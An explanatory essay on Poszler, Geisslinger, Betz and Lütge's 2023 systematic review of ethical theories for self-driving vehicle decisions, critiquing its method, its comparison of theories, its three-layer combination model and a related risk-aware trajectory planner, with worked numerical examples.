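# Ethical Theories for Self-Driving Vehicles: The 2023 Systematic Review by Poszler, Geisslinger, Betz and Lütge

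## What the review asked and how it was done

A self-driving vehicle's software must repeatedly decide where on the road to drive and how fast, and these decisions affect the risk to passengers, cyclists and other drivers. For more than a decade, philosophers, engineers and psychologists have argued over which ethical theory, if any, should guide the programming. Some want the vehicle to cause the least total harm. Others want it to follow fixed rules, protect whoever would fare worst, or do what most people say they would want.

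In *Applying ethical theories to the decision-making of self-driving vehicles* (2023), Poszler, Geisslinger and colleagues reviewed 101 publications and listed other scholars' arguments for and against each ethical theory. They concluded that no theory is enough by itself and sketched a three-layer model that combines the theories. The review appeared in the journal *Technology in Society*, and Franziska Poszler reprinted it as the second essay of her doctoral dissertation (2024).

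### Why steering has moral content

A trajectory is a path, with speeds, that the vehicle could follow over the next few seconds. Planning software can generate many trajectories at once and score each with a formula called the cost function. The vehicle follows the lowest-scoring trajectory for one short time step, and then the software starts again. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner whose score normally adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress.

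A hard constraint excludes a trajectory outright, while a soft one adds a penalty to its score. Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk, which a trajectory may exceed only when no permitted alternative exists. In their example, overtaking some cyclists would exceed the limit, so the vehicle stays behind them. They set the limit above zero because a vehicle that accepted no risk could not drive.

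Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it, for one road user. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, takes an example from a Google patent. A vehicle waits behind a truck that hides the traffic light and could move into the left lane for a better view. The inventors gave each bad outcome a magnitude and a probability. An oncoming vehicle hitting the car has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, for a penalty of 1. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only illustrations, but someone still had to decide that hitting the pedestrian is five times as bad as the collision with the oncoming vehicle, because sensors can't measure that ratio.

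The same thing happens when a vehicle passes a cyclist. In an invented example, a close pass exposes the cyclist to a risk of 80 in a million and the passenger, who is far from the oncoming traffic, to a risk of 5 in a million. A wide pass lowers the cyclist's risk to 16 and raises the passenger's to 50. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner with three possible risk costs. The egoistic cost counts only the risk to the vehicle's own side and is lower for the close pass. The altruistic cost counts only the risk to others and is lower for the wide pass. The collective cost averages the two and is also lower for the wide pass, but doubling the passenger's risk on the wide pass would reverse this.

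Software written without explicit ethics still has ethical consequences. A planner with no term for a cyclist's risk still affects that risk through where it positions the vehicle in the lane. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that vehicles distribute risk in regular traffic whether or not anyone intends it, and that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" does not settle how they should distribute it. The risks are tiny on any one trip, but Goodall points out that once software determines how risk is distributed, any imbalance in risk leads to a matching imbalance in actual crashes.

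Public discussion has mostly focused on a rarer case, the unavoidable crash. It draws on the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that the philosopher Philippa Foot began in 1967, in which saving some people means that another dies. In Goodall's version for vehicles, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel and the car cannot brake in time. It must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant. A human driver would react by instinct, but programmers may have set the vehicle's response years earlier.

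In both the crash and the cyclist case, a ranking of trajectories determines who bears the danger, though the stakes differ. The thought experiment treats every outcome as certain, whereas a real vehicle has to work with probabilities. It might be 90 percent sure that it has detected a pedestrian and estimate a 70 percent chance that she will step out.

### The questions and the search

Poszler and Christoph Lütge come from business ethics and the ethics of AI at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Maximilian Geisslinger worked there in automotive engineering, and Johannes Betz is an engineer who works on autonomous vehicles. The review is one product of a project on autonomous driving ethics that Lütge led with the engineer Markus Lienkamp, according to IEAI's *ANDRE* (2024), the project page of TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence.

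Poszler, Geisslinger, Betz and Lütge asked what the advantages and disadvantages are of applying particular ethical theories to the decisions of self-driving vehicles, and how ethical theories can be integrated into those decisions. They did not ask which theory is correct. In the second question, "integrate" can mean building a theory into a vehicle or fitting several theories together, and the review covers both.

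Poszler ran the search on 31 July 2023. She looked for texts in English that paired a word such as "ethics", "moral" or "norm" with a phrase such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous vehicle". ScienceDirect returned 457 hits, Scopus 215, Web of Science 117 and EBSCO Business Source Premier 95, for a total of 884, or 715 without duplicates. Screening by title and abstract left 77. She then checked the reference lists of those 77 and used Google Scholar to find later works citing them, which added 24 texts for a total of 101. The search had no start date and did not require peer review, so book chapters, conference papers and pieces for practitioners were eligible.

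The search terms help explain why almost a quarter of the sample came from following citations. In three of the four databases the query covered only titles, and it left out the phrase "autonomous driving". It would not have matched the title of Goodall's 2016 paper, which has no word for a vehicle, or that of *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), which the review's own authors wrote with Lienkamp and colleagues. Both papers are in the sample, presumably because the reviewers found them through citations. They would have missed a paper with a similar title and no citation link to the first 77.

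Poszler and colleagues kept publications that apply ethical theories to a vehicle's decisions. They dropped work on autonomous systems in general, on the wider social effects of self-driving vehicles, on public trust, on governance and liability, and on how to educate engineers. They also dropped publications that only debate whether vehicles should make ethical decisions at all. They reason that vehicles will in practice end up in situations that call for such decisions, so it is worth knowing which theories could guide them.

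### From publications to a table of arguments

The authors read all 101 publications in full and coded them from the bottom up. They began without a list of themes, labelled individual statements, grouped the labels into themes, and grouped the themes into three broad dimensions: the ethical theories themselves, their advantages and disadvantages, and the solutions that scholars have suggested. Poszler did the analysis and Geisslinger validated it. The authors sort each argument about advantages and disadvantages as social, moral or legal, or functional, where "functional" covers whether engineers can implement a theory and whether it works.

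For example, Goodall writes that engineers can adjust a vehicle's risk settings if it behaves unsafely. Poszler and colleagues list this as an advantage of risk ethics, the study of how risks may be imposed and shared. They place it among the functional arguments, under wide applicability, and give the number of Goodall's paper. Readers can therefore trace the entry to its source, which is a strength of the tables. But Goodall makes the point in passing and reports no test of it, and the entry looks the same as one that rests on an experiment.

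The coding was also less bottom-up than the description suggests. The arguments may have emerged from the texts, but the authors say in a footnote that they took the grouping of the theories from a 2022 article by Sætra and Danaher on forms of ethics.

### What the 101 publications look like

Of the 101 publications, 70 are journal articles, 22 are conference papers, 8 are book chapters and one is a white paper. Engineering and transport account for 29 of them, ethics and philosophy for 25 and computer science for 17, with the rest spread over the social sciences, business and other categories.

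The earliest publications in the sample date from 2014, but the field may be a little older, since Goodall cites a 2013 conference paper by Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin on autonomous vehicles and moral agency. Simulation studies became more common late in the period. No two-year span before 2022 had more than two, while 2022 and the first seven months of 2023 had eight.

Two of the authors also rated how practical each publication is, first separately and then together where they disagreed. They then recorded whether each publication combines two or more theories.

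| What the publication offers | Publications | Of these, combining theories |
|---|---|---|
| No remark on technical implementation | 71 | 0 |
| A conceptual model or framework | 11 | 10 |
| A concrete function or algorithm | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 101 | 29 |

Poszler and colleagues report that more practical publications combine theories more, but much of this correlation comes from the definitions. A publication counts as combining theories only if it proposes a model or an algorithm that does so. A philosopher who argues at length for mixing utilitarianism with duties but doesn't discuss implementation therefore scores zero. The 71 publications in the first row were almost bound to score zero too.

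The other two rows are more informative. Of the 30 publications that propose something to build, 29 combine theories, which suggests that people who try to write a decision procedure rarely use only one. Even so, the count of 29 may be too high. One of the review's three examples of a concrete proposal is a 2023 highway algorithm by Pickering and D'Souza, whose title refers to deontological ethics. The review's list of implemented theories includes it only under deontology, yet it must be among the 19 counted as combinations.

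### What the method can show

A review of this kind can establish which arguments have been made and by whom, but not whether they are sound, which Poszler and colleagues do not grade. The number of references for a claim also does not measure how well supported it is. The tables cite 23 publications for the claim that people prefer vehicles that minimise deaths. These include a 2016 paper by Bonnefon and colleagues, who surveyed people about it, and a 2018 essay by Wolkenstein on recent debates about the trolley dilemma. The two are not independent pieces of evidence, and many of the 23 may rely on the same few surveys.

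The exclusions also affect the tables. In the row on whether a theory takes account of obligations and responsibility, the authors found advantages for only two theories. They suggest that blank cells may point to gaps in research, but a blank in this row could just as well reflect the decision to leave out the literature on responsibility and liability. The authors also set aside at the start the question of whether vehicles should make ethical decisions at all, then include it in their list of open questions at the end.

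The authors favoured risk ethics before they surveyed the literature, and had argued for it in their 2021 paper. TUM's *ANDRE Autonomous Driving Ethics*, the university's description of the project, gives the "decisive disadvantages" of deontology and utilitarianism as the reason for focusing on risk ethics. Three of the 101 publications are by members of the team, and two of the advantages that the tables list for risk ethics cite only the team's own papers. The review's favourable view of risk ethics isn't wrong for these reasons, but it wasn't a discovery of the survey.

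Poszler and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They expect the sample to lean towards Western theories, since much of the debate comes from European and American scholars. Restricting the search to English can only have strengthened this lean. They describe their list of theories as fairly comprehensive but not complete. They also say that their findings are not normative claims. The review covers what engineers could do and what might follow, and leaves what they should do to later work. However, in the closing discussion of her dissertation, Poszler concedes that sorting arguments into advantages and disadvantages already involves judging them.

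## The case for and against each ethical theory

Poszler and colleagues compare deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism, contractualism, risk ethics and descriptive ethics under nine criteria. The three social criteria are whether people can understand and predict the vehicle's behaviour, whether the results are good for society overall, and whether they match what people want. The three moral or legal criteria are human rights, equal treatment, and attention to obligations and responsibility. The three functional criteria are how many traffic situations a theory covers, whether engineers can implement it effectively, and how well it corresponds to real driving.

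Poszler and her colleagues use each criterion twice, once for advantages and once for disadvantages, so a theory can have entries on both sides. For example, they list both for maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Its advantage is that it gives a unique decision in almost every situation, and its disadvantage is that it gives no decision when two people's prospects are perfectly symmetrical.

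The review leaves metaethics, the study of what morality is, out of the comparison because it does not directly guide a vehicle's decisions. The review includes under metaethics questions such as whether one moral framework could suit every culture, and whether passengers, manufacturers or governments should set a vehicle's ethics. The question of who decides belongs more to political philosophy, but answering it wouldn't determine which of two trajectories the software should take.

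### Rules and character

Deontology is the view that whether an act is right depends on whether it follows duties or rules, not only on its results. A vehicle could be required to obey traffic law, stay in its lane, spare people who are not involved, and follow Kant's prohibition on using people merely as a means. Engineers can write these rules as constraints, often in order of priority.

The best argument for having self-driving vehicles follow rules is predictability. Other drivers can learn a rule such as "stay in the lane and make an emergency stop", and the vehicle needs little information about the situation to follow it. Rules can also protect a person from being sacrificed for the greater good.

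The main difficulty is that software follows rules literally. A vehicle forbidden to cross a double yellow line will keep to its side even when crossing would be safer. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, gives an example based on Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Braking before a collision might give the occupants whiplash, so a vehicle that followed the law literally might not brake.

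Putting the rules in order of priority does not solve this. Goodall (2016) considers a proposal for a vehicle that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If a crash with another car were likely, this vehicle might accelerate for a 1 percent chance of avoiding it, even though braking would lead to a slower, much less severe crash. Treating the rules as soft constraints would help, but someone would have to set the penalty for breaking them, and other drivers could no longer count on the vehicle staying on its side of the yellow line.

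Virtue ethics is the view that right action expresses good character traits, such as fairness or care. In reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward and penalty, engineers could reward behaviour that shows these traits. They could also give the traits different weights in different vehicles. For example, respect for traffic law might have less weight in a self-driving ambulance than in a taxi, because an ambulance must get patients to hospital quickly. Engineers might still forbid the ambulance from harming third parties.

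This attention to roles is the strongest point in the theory's favour. However, the ambulance example supports the theory less than it seems to, because a utilitarian could give ambulances the same permissions on the grounds that delay harms the patient, and a deontologist could write separate rules for emergency vehicles. Against the theory, Poszler and colleagues report that nobody has offered a clear process for making virtuous decisions, that scholars disagree on which virtues to include, and that virtues can conflict. If a vehicle learns its virtues from experience, investigators may also be unable to trace why it acted as it did.

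### Total harm and the worst-off

Utilitarianism holds that the right act produces the greatest total good, which in this literature usually means the least total harm. It translates well into a cost function, with expected harm as the main penalty and perhaps smaller ones for discomfort or energy use. The case for it is that fewer people die and that it adapts to circumstances no rule anticipated.

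In the standard counterexample to utilitarianism, as presented by Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022) in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars*, a beam falls in front of a vehicle on a fast road. The vehicle can hit the beam and kill its passenger, swerve left and kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, or swerve right and probably kill a motorcyclist with one. A utilitarian vehicle swerves right because only that option leaves a chance that everyone survives. If every vehicle did this, people who take safety precautions would become the preferred targets, and some might stop wearing helmets. Arfini and colleagues also discuss a case in which two human drivers block every lane of a bridge, knowing that a utilitarian vehicle will swerve off the bridge to avoid them.

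A utilitarian can answer that a proper calculation would include these effects. If the policy leads people to stop wearing helmets, it doesn't minimise harm in the long run. This may defend the theory, but planning software that scores only the next few seconds would still leave out the long-run effects. Someone would have to work them out beforehand and build the result into the software.

Poszler and colleagues also list 19 publications objecting that a utilitarian vehicle would need information it cannot get, such as the exact harm to everyone involved. But they record much the same objection to deontology, contractualism and risk ethics, so it gives little reason to choose one of these four theories over another.

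Contractualism is the view that the right principles are those people would agree to, or could not reasonably reject, under fair conditions. In the best-known version, John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they would occupy. In 2017, Leben proposed an algorithm that applies this idea through a rule called maximin. The vehicle estimates each person's chance of survival under each action and picks the action whose lowest chance is highest. Suppose two people have chances of 60 and 90 percent if the vehicle swerves, and 50 and 99 percent if it brakes. The vehicle swerves, because 60 is more than 50. If the lowest chances are equal, a variant called leximin compares the second-lowest.

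Maximin protects the most vulnerable person, and nobody can adjust the principle to suit themselves. But it doesn't take into account how many people are harmed, so it would allow any number of severe injuries to prevent one death. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, raise another objection, about probability. Suppose one option gives a single person a 1 percent chance of the greatest possible harm and leaves everyone else unhurt. Under the other option, that person and a whole crowd are each certain to suffer 99 percent of that harm. Maximin requires the second option, however large the crowd is.

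That second result depends on comparing harms without their probabilities. If the rule compared risks, the worst-off person would face a risk of 0.01 in one option and 0.99 in the other, and the crowd would be safe. The objection about severe injuries would remain. The helmet problem would remain too, because a vehicle following maximin would also steer towards the person most likely to survive.

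It is also unclear whether the veil of ignorance leads to maximin. Poszler and colleagues list, among the arguments for utilitarianism, the claim that minimising total harm is the rational choice for people who do not know what position they will be in. Scholars have used nearly the same thought experiment to support both maximin and utilitarianism. Which theory it supports depends largely on how cautious the people behind the veil are, and the thought experiment does not settle that.

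### Measured risk and public opinion

Risk ethics concerns how risks may be shared and limited. Software applies it by estimating the risk to each road user, then balancing these risks against each other or keeping them below a threshold. The main argument for the theory is that it applies to every ordinary trip as well as to crashes. It can also account for responsibility by shifting risk towards those who bring danger into traffic.

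It can also move risk between people without their consent. Goodall describes a patent in which a vehicle driving between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck and closer to the car, presumably because a crash with the car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. If people on low incomes own most of the small cars, the software would unintentionally put them at a disadvantage. Poszler et al. also list the difficulty of putting a value on harm, the loss of privacy from collecting so much data, and the likelihood that a vehicle which only minimised risk would often stop.

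Descriptive ethics is the study of what people judge to be right, here mostly through surveys and experiments. Engineers could turn survey answers into weights or train the software to imitate human drivers. People might then trust and buy the vehicles because they behave as people would like. However, people's answers vary with their characteristics and with the design of the study, and some preferences are discriminatory. Respondents in various studies preferred to spare the young over the old, women over men and, less consistently, the rich over the poor. A vehicle often couldn't act on such preferences because its sensors can hardly detect such traits.

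### Why the count is not a ranking

Poszler and colleagues do not total their entries, so the counts in the table below are this report's own. They show under how many of the nine criteria the review lists at least one advantage or at least one disadvantage.

| Theory | Criteria with an advantage | Criteria with a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 6 | 7 |
| Virtue ethics | 5 | 5 |
| Utilitarianism | 6 | 8 |
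| Contractualism | 7 | 6 |
| Risk ethics | 8 | 4 |
| Descriptive ethics | 6 | 9 |

The numbers do not show that risk ethics is the best theory, even though it appears to come out ahead, because an empty cell may only mean that nobody looked at that issue. Deontology, for example, has no entry in either table for obligations and responsibility, although a theory built on duties surely has advantages or disadvantages there. Virtue ethics has few listed disadvantages partly because few people have written about it in this field. Its five cells rest on only five publications.

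Each cell also counts once, whether it holds a passing remark or a serious objection with dozens of references. Descriptive ethics has disadvantages under all nine criteria partly because it shares a column with the trolley problem. One entry in that column is that the trolley problem draws too much attention to a rare situation, but this is not an objection to asking people about ordinary driving.

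### Does minimising total harm treat people equally?

Scholars have defended minimising total harm as equal treatment and attacked it as discrimination. Defenders assess each person's risk when the vehicle is programmed, before anyone knows who will be standing where. Suppose a vehicle must hit either one person or a group of five, and each of the six people is equally likely to be in any of the six places. Each person's chance of being hit is one in six if the vehicle always hits the one, and five in six if it always hits the five. All six therefore have the same reason to prefer the rule that spares the larger group.

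Germany's ethics commission on automated driving reasoned similarly in 2017. Geisslinger and colleagues report that it ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. But it saw no violation of human dignity in minimising the number of victims on the basis of probabilities, as long as the victims' identities are not yet known.

One person ends up bearing all of the harm, which is terrible for that person, but a fair procedure such as a lottery can also produce an unequal result. The defence fails because, unlike in a fair lottery, people in traffic do not all face the same risk beforehand. A motorcyclist who always wears a helmet can know in advance that she will lose every choice between her and a rider without one. Someone who usually drives alone will more often be the one person than one of the five.

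Goodall suggests that the software might ignore information such as whether a rider wears a helmet. It would then treat the two motorcyclists equally again, but more riders would die because the vehicle would sometimes hit the one without a helmet. This wouldn't help the person who drives alone, because a rule that minimises the number of victims has to count people. The defence is therefore strongest for a vehicle that considers only the number of people, and even then it holds only roughly.

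### Do public preferences carry moral authority?

According to Geisslinger and colleagues, most participants in a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan agreed that utilitarian vehicles were the most moral, but tended to prefer riding in vehicles that would protect them at all costs. This pattern is common in the field. Poszler and colleagues cite 23 publications on the public's preference for minimising deaths and 27 on its reluctance to adopt vehicles that do so, with ten publications on both lists.

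The two attitudes do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can think that everyone's vehicle should minimise deaths and still want an exception for their own. But engineers who tried to do what people want would still have to choose between what people endorse as a policy and what they would buy, and they could not settle that choice from the surveys.

Some scholars in the sample argue that preferences from well-conducted research can have legitimate moral weight. Others reply that a vehicle trained by observing people learns what is common, which may not be ethical. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) show how much the method of turning survey answers into a decision matters. They used answers from the 51,122 respondents who completed all 13 dilemmas in the Moral Machine, a large online survey that asked whom a vehicle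 with failing brakes should hit. They wrote six moral principles as simple formulas and measured how often each person's choices fitted each principle. Then they gave the principles seats in an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates, in proportion to their support, and compared voting methods.

A system in which delegates could score each option 1, 0 or −1 seemed to work well on average, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers formulated the principles. One formula favoured saving the most years of life. The researchers assumed that children were 10 years old, adults 35 and seniors 60, with a life expectancy of 85. A child therefore counted for 75 years and a senior for 25, a three-to-one ratio that the respondents never voted for. Kuilman and colleagues also left out gender, fitness and social status because none of their chosen theories distinguishes people on those grounds.

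Leaving these preferences out was sensible, but it shows that moral theory had already determined which preferences would count. Surveys can show whether people will accept a policy, and they may help in choosing among permissible policies. They can't establish which policies are permissible, because a preference for saving the rich would then be as valid as any other.

### Is risk ethics a rival theory or a way of measuring?

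Poszler and colleagues call risk ethics an integral part of a vehicle's ethical decisions, mainly because it suits planning software, which already works with probabilities. They add that a Google patent describes strategies for distributing risk, and that the European Commission has recommended managing dilemmas by principles of risk distribution. They also think a combined model can incorporate risk at every level, including the design of surveys.

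These are good reasons for a vehicle to calculate risk, but they don't settle how it should share that risk. If the wide pass in the previous section's cyclist example raised the passenger's risk to 75 in a million instead of 50, the close pass would have the lower total risk, at 85 against 91. The wide pass would have the lower maximum individual risk, at 75 against 80, so two engineers who agreed on all the numbers could still disagree about which pass the vehicle should make.

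The rules for settling such cases mostly come from the other theories. In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues considered three: minimise total risk, minimise the differences between people's risks, or apply maximin. They noted that minimising total risk corresponds to utilitarianism, and maximin is the rule Leben drew from contractualism. Goodall also describes risk management as based on utilitarianism. Minimising differences is no better as a complete theory, since it would prefer two certain deaths to a 1 percent chance of a slight injury to one person. When Geisslinger and colleagues later built their planner, they combined five principles.

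One can still argue that risk ethics is more than measurement. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out that traditional moral philosophy mostly assumed that outcomes are known. Most people think it wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian and acceptable to drive with a chance of 1 in a billion, but it is far from clear where the standard theories would draw the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that maximising expected utility, the usual method for handling uncertainty, may be hard to reconcile with absolute moral constraints. For instance, a duty never to kill does not specify what chance of killing is acceptable.

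In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to fill this gap with two principles that account for the rights of both the people exposed to a risk and those who impose it. The resulting theory of risk could conflict with utilitarianism about a particular trajectory, but the conflict would come from its account of rights. Risk ethics is better understood as a set of questions that arise for any ethical theory when outcomes are uncertain. Listing it beside utilitarianism and contractualism makes it look like a competitor, when in practice it often relies on those theories to resolve them.

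The listing may also favour risk ethics. Six of the eight cells listing its advantages cite earlier work by members of the team, as does one of the four listing its disadvantages. Self-citation is not unusual in these tables, and all six advantage cells for utilitarianism also cite the team's work. For deontology, however, the team's work appears more often in the disadvantage cells (four of seven) than in the advantage cells (two of six).

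The review's tables can list similar features as an advantage of one theory and a disadvantage of another. Poszler and colleagues count it against utilitarianism that people find its calculations hard to follow in real time, and in favour of risk ethics that investigators can inspect its calculations afterwards. Both points could apply to either theory, since the two typically use a cost function, but the tables don't list transparency as an advantage of utilitarianism or a lack of it as a disadvantage of risk ethics.

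## Whether the theories can be combined in one vehicle

Every theory in the review's tables has disadvantages as well as advantages, and Poszler and colleagues conclude that engineers need to combine theories. They expect the strengths of one theory to make up for the weaknesses of another. They also cite scholars who think an algorithm that mixes theories would be closer to the flexibility of human moral judgment and would therefore be more widely accepted.

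The tables alone can't support this conclusion, because they don't compare combinations, which will have drawbacks too. An engineer needs to know whether a particular combination does better than the best single theory, and that depends on the details of the combination.

### The three-layer model

The first layer of the review's model is a cost function that can combine several principles, such as low total risk, equal treatment and comfort. The second layer consists of rules and risk thresholds that restrict which trajectories the vehicle may choose. The third layer sets how much each principle counts in the cost function, which rules apply and how high the risk thresholds are. Poszler and colleagues suggest that designers make these choices by drawing on contractualism, virtue ethics, descriptive ethics and other principles, such as considering who caused a dangerous situation.

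Some theories appear in more than one part of the model. Contractualism can supply maximin as a principle for the vehicle, and designers can also use its veil of ignorance as a survey method. Risk ethics applies to all three layers, and metaethical questions apply to the model as a whole.

The layers are not a sequence of steps, because a vehicle could apply a rule by removing the forbidden trajectories before it calculates any costs, and designers would do most of the third layer's work before the vehicle drove.

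### A worked example

Suppose a self-driving vehicle is passing a cyclist while a car approaches in the opposite lane. It can keep its position, shift sideways within its lane, or cross the centre line. The risks below are invented and given in thousandths.

| Trajectory | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total risk | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep position | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
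| Shift within the lane | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

A vehicle that minimises total risk crosses the line, while one that minimises the largest individual risk shifts within its lane. If the vehicle minimises the sum of the two figures, it crosses, because crossing has the lowest sum, 10. This simple mixture therefore makes the utilitarian choice.

Now suppose the second layer forbids crossing the line. The vehicle shifts within its lane, because shifting scores 12 and keeping its position scores 14, and the lower score is preferred. But if the designers weight total risk four times as heavily as the largest risk, keeping position scores 38 and shifting scores 39, so the vehicle keeps its position and the cyclist's risk is 6 instead of 3. The vehicle keeps its position whenever total risk is weighted more than three times as heavily as the largest risk. If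 the designers also set a risk threshold of 5 for each person, keeping position is excluded and the vehicle shifts again.

All of these versions use the same two principles. The vehicle's choice depends on a weight and a threshold, and the model doesn't specify either one. Poszler and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a study of this kind could not have provided them. They also leave open which rules a vehicle may never break, whether the weights should change in dangerous situations, and what conflicts will arise between the theories once engineers combine them.

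The third layer is supposed to settle such matters, but its sources can conflict. Contractualism might support a heavy weight on the largest risk, while a survey might show that most people care more about the total. The model has no rule for resolving such conflicts. It turns the choice between utilitarianism and contractualism into the choice of a number, which is some progress, because designers can publish a number and change it. But the model excludes very little. It would even allow a vehicle that put its owner first, since the review lists protecting the owner among the further principles that scholars have proposed.

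### Other ways of combining theories

Threshold deontology keeps a rule in force until breaking it would prevent enough harm. In the example, crossing the line lowers the total risk by 2 compared with the best permitted trajectory. If the designers set the threshold at a reduction of 1, the vehicle crosses, but if they set it at 5, it doesn't. Unlike a limit on risk, this threshold lifts a prohibition instead of imposing one. It makes rules less rigid, but someone again has to choose the number.

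Designers can avoid weights by applying principles in order. As Poszler and colleagues describe it, a method that Németh proposed in 2022 first looks for the route with the lowest probability of a critical conflict. If serious injury still seems likely, the method favours routes that spare people not already involved, and as a last resort it chooses at random. In ordinary traffic, where the software predicts no serious injury, only the first principle applies.

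*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out ethical valence theory, in which every road user has a claim on how the vehicle behaves, and the claim is stronger the worse the person's injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a ranking by category that is meant to reflect what the public finds acceptable. The vehicle's "moral profile" then determines which claims it is most sensitive to. Poszler and colleagues give the risk-averse altruist and the threshold egoist as examples.

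The theory is partly consequentialist, because it judges actions by how they affect people's welfare. But like contractualism, it forbids adding up different people's claims, so a vehicle that followed it could not use the total in the table above. Evans and colleagues do not fix the categories. They mention age and profession as possibilities, but note that the German ethics commission's ban on distinctions by personal features would seem to leave only types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. They also don't say which ethical policy is right, so designers still have to choose one.

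### The 2023 trajectory planner

Geisslinger and colleagues published their five-principle planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023, before the review appeared. The planner extends their 2021 framework and fits the later three-layer model well.

The planner predicts where other road users will go and estimates the probability of a collision for each trajectory. It then estimates the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a person is protected by a vehicle. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted this estimate to American crash data and deliberately left out age and gender.

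Next, the planner sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), lists them as physically invalid, invalid because of a collision, invalid because the risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. The planner always chooses from the highest level available. If no trajectory is valid, it considers only risk, ignoring comfort and progress.

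This arrangement ensures that the vehicle always has a trajectory to follow, but it can make a stricter limit less protective. In the worked example, with crossing forbidden and total risk weighted four times as heavily, a limit of 5 makes the vehicle shift within its lane. A limit of 2 would rule out both remaining trajectories. The vehicle would then use the cost function to choose between them and would keep its position, which is worse for the cyclist.

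The risk part of the cost function has four terms. In the dissertation's version, with n road users, it is:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

Each w is a weight. J_B represents utilitarianism and is the average risk to all road users. J_E represents equality and is the average difference in risk between two people. J_M represents maximin and is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that brings it into a similar range to the other terms. J_R represents responsibility and is the sum of everyone's risks after each is multiplied by a number from 0 to just under 1, according to how responsible that person is for the danger. The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, is applied through the validity levels.

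Subtracting the responsibility term reduces how much a person's risk counts in the average. If a cyclist runs a red light and the software assigns her a responsibility of 0.4, her risk counts 60 percent as much as it normally would. The software also assigns drivers a small responsibility for the danger a heavy vehicle brings into traffic, even if they do nothing wrong.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally and compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They focused on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most of the others were close to zero.

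Both planners that considered risk, the ethical and the selfish, lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to its own vehicle, and their risk fell by more than the vehicle's rose. However, harm to people outside the vehicle in the simulated accidents was similar under both planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of accidents. The other road users did not react to the vehicle, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test.

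These results show that a planner can protect other people better if it counts their risk. But a purely utilitarian planner would also count that risk, and the 2023 paper did not compare one with a planner that combines theories, so the results don't show that combining theories helps.

### Setting the weights by survey

Geisslinger later tried to set the weights with an online survey, the kind of work the review assigns to its third layer. Participants answered nine questions, each asking them to choose between two options that gave two unnamed people different probabilities and amounts of harm. In one question, both options had the same average risk, but the first had a larger difference between the two people's risks and a smaller maximum harm. Participants who chose the first option gave maximin more weight than equality. Geisslinger then calculated the weights that best fitted each participant's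 answers.

The 247 survey participants gave priority to the lowest average risk and seemed to care less about equality. With weights from the survey, the planner still protected pedestrians and cyclists better than a selfish planner did. However, Geisslinger reports that the equality principle in particular seemed to contribute to this protection, which European experts and legislation call for. Designers who wanted both public support and strong protection for cyclists would therefore have to decide which mattered more.

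The sample was not representative, and the answers varied widely. Geisslinger averaged them to get one set of weights, but describes an average as a compromise rather than a consensus.

### What happens to a theory in a mixture

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the planner in 2023. Poszler and colleagues cite this criticism in a footnote, where they concede that theories may depart from their original conceptions once engineers integrate them. They accept that anyone who gives a strict principle such as maximin a new meaning must say so openly.

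The planner's maximin term can depart greatly from strict maximin, which never allows making the worst-off person's position worse for the benefit of others. Because the planner includes the term in a weighted sum, a large enough reduction in average risk can justify doing so. The term also ignores probabilities, which Leben's algorithm takes into account.

The arguments for a theory may not support an altered version of it. If people behind the veil of ignorance would refuse to trade the position of the worst-off for other benefits, their choice doesn't support a formula that makes such trades. The formula might still be a good one, but it needs its own defence. Evans and colleagues similarly expect that few theories would keep their original form if they had to fit public attitudes.

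### Do combined theories correct each other?

Poszler and colleagues expect combined theories to reduce each other's disadvantages, but say empirical research still has to show whether they do. They also concede that a mixture such as the planner's may in theory keep the disadvantages of both utilitarianism and maximin. Some of these claims can be checked by calculation.

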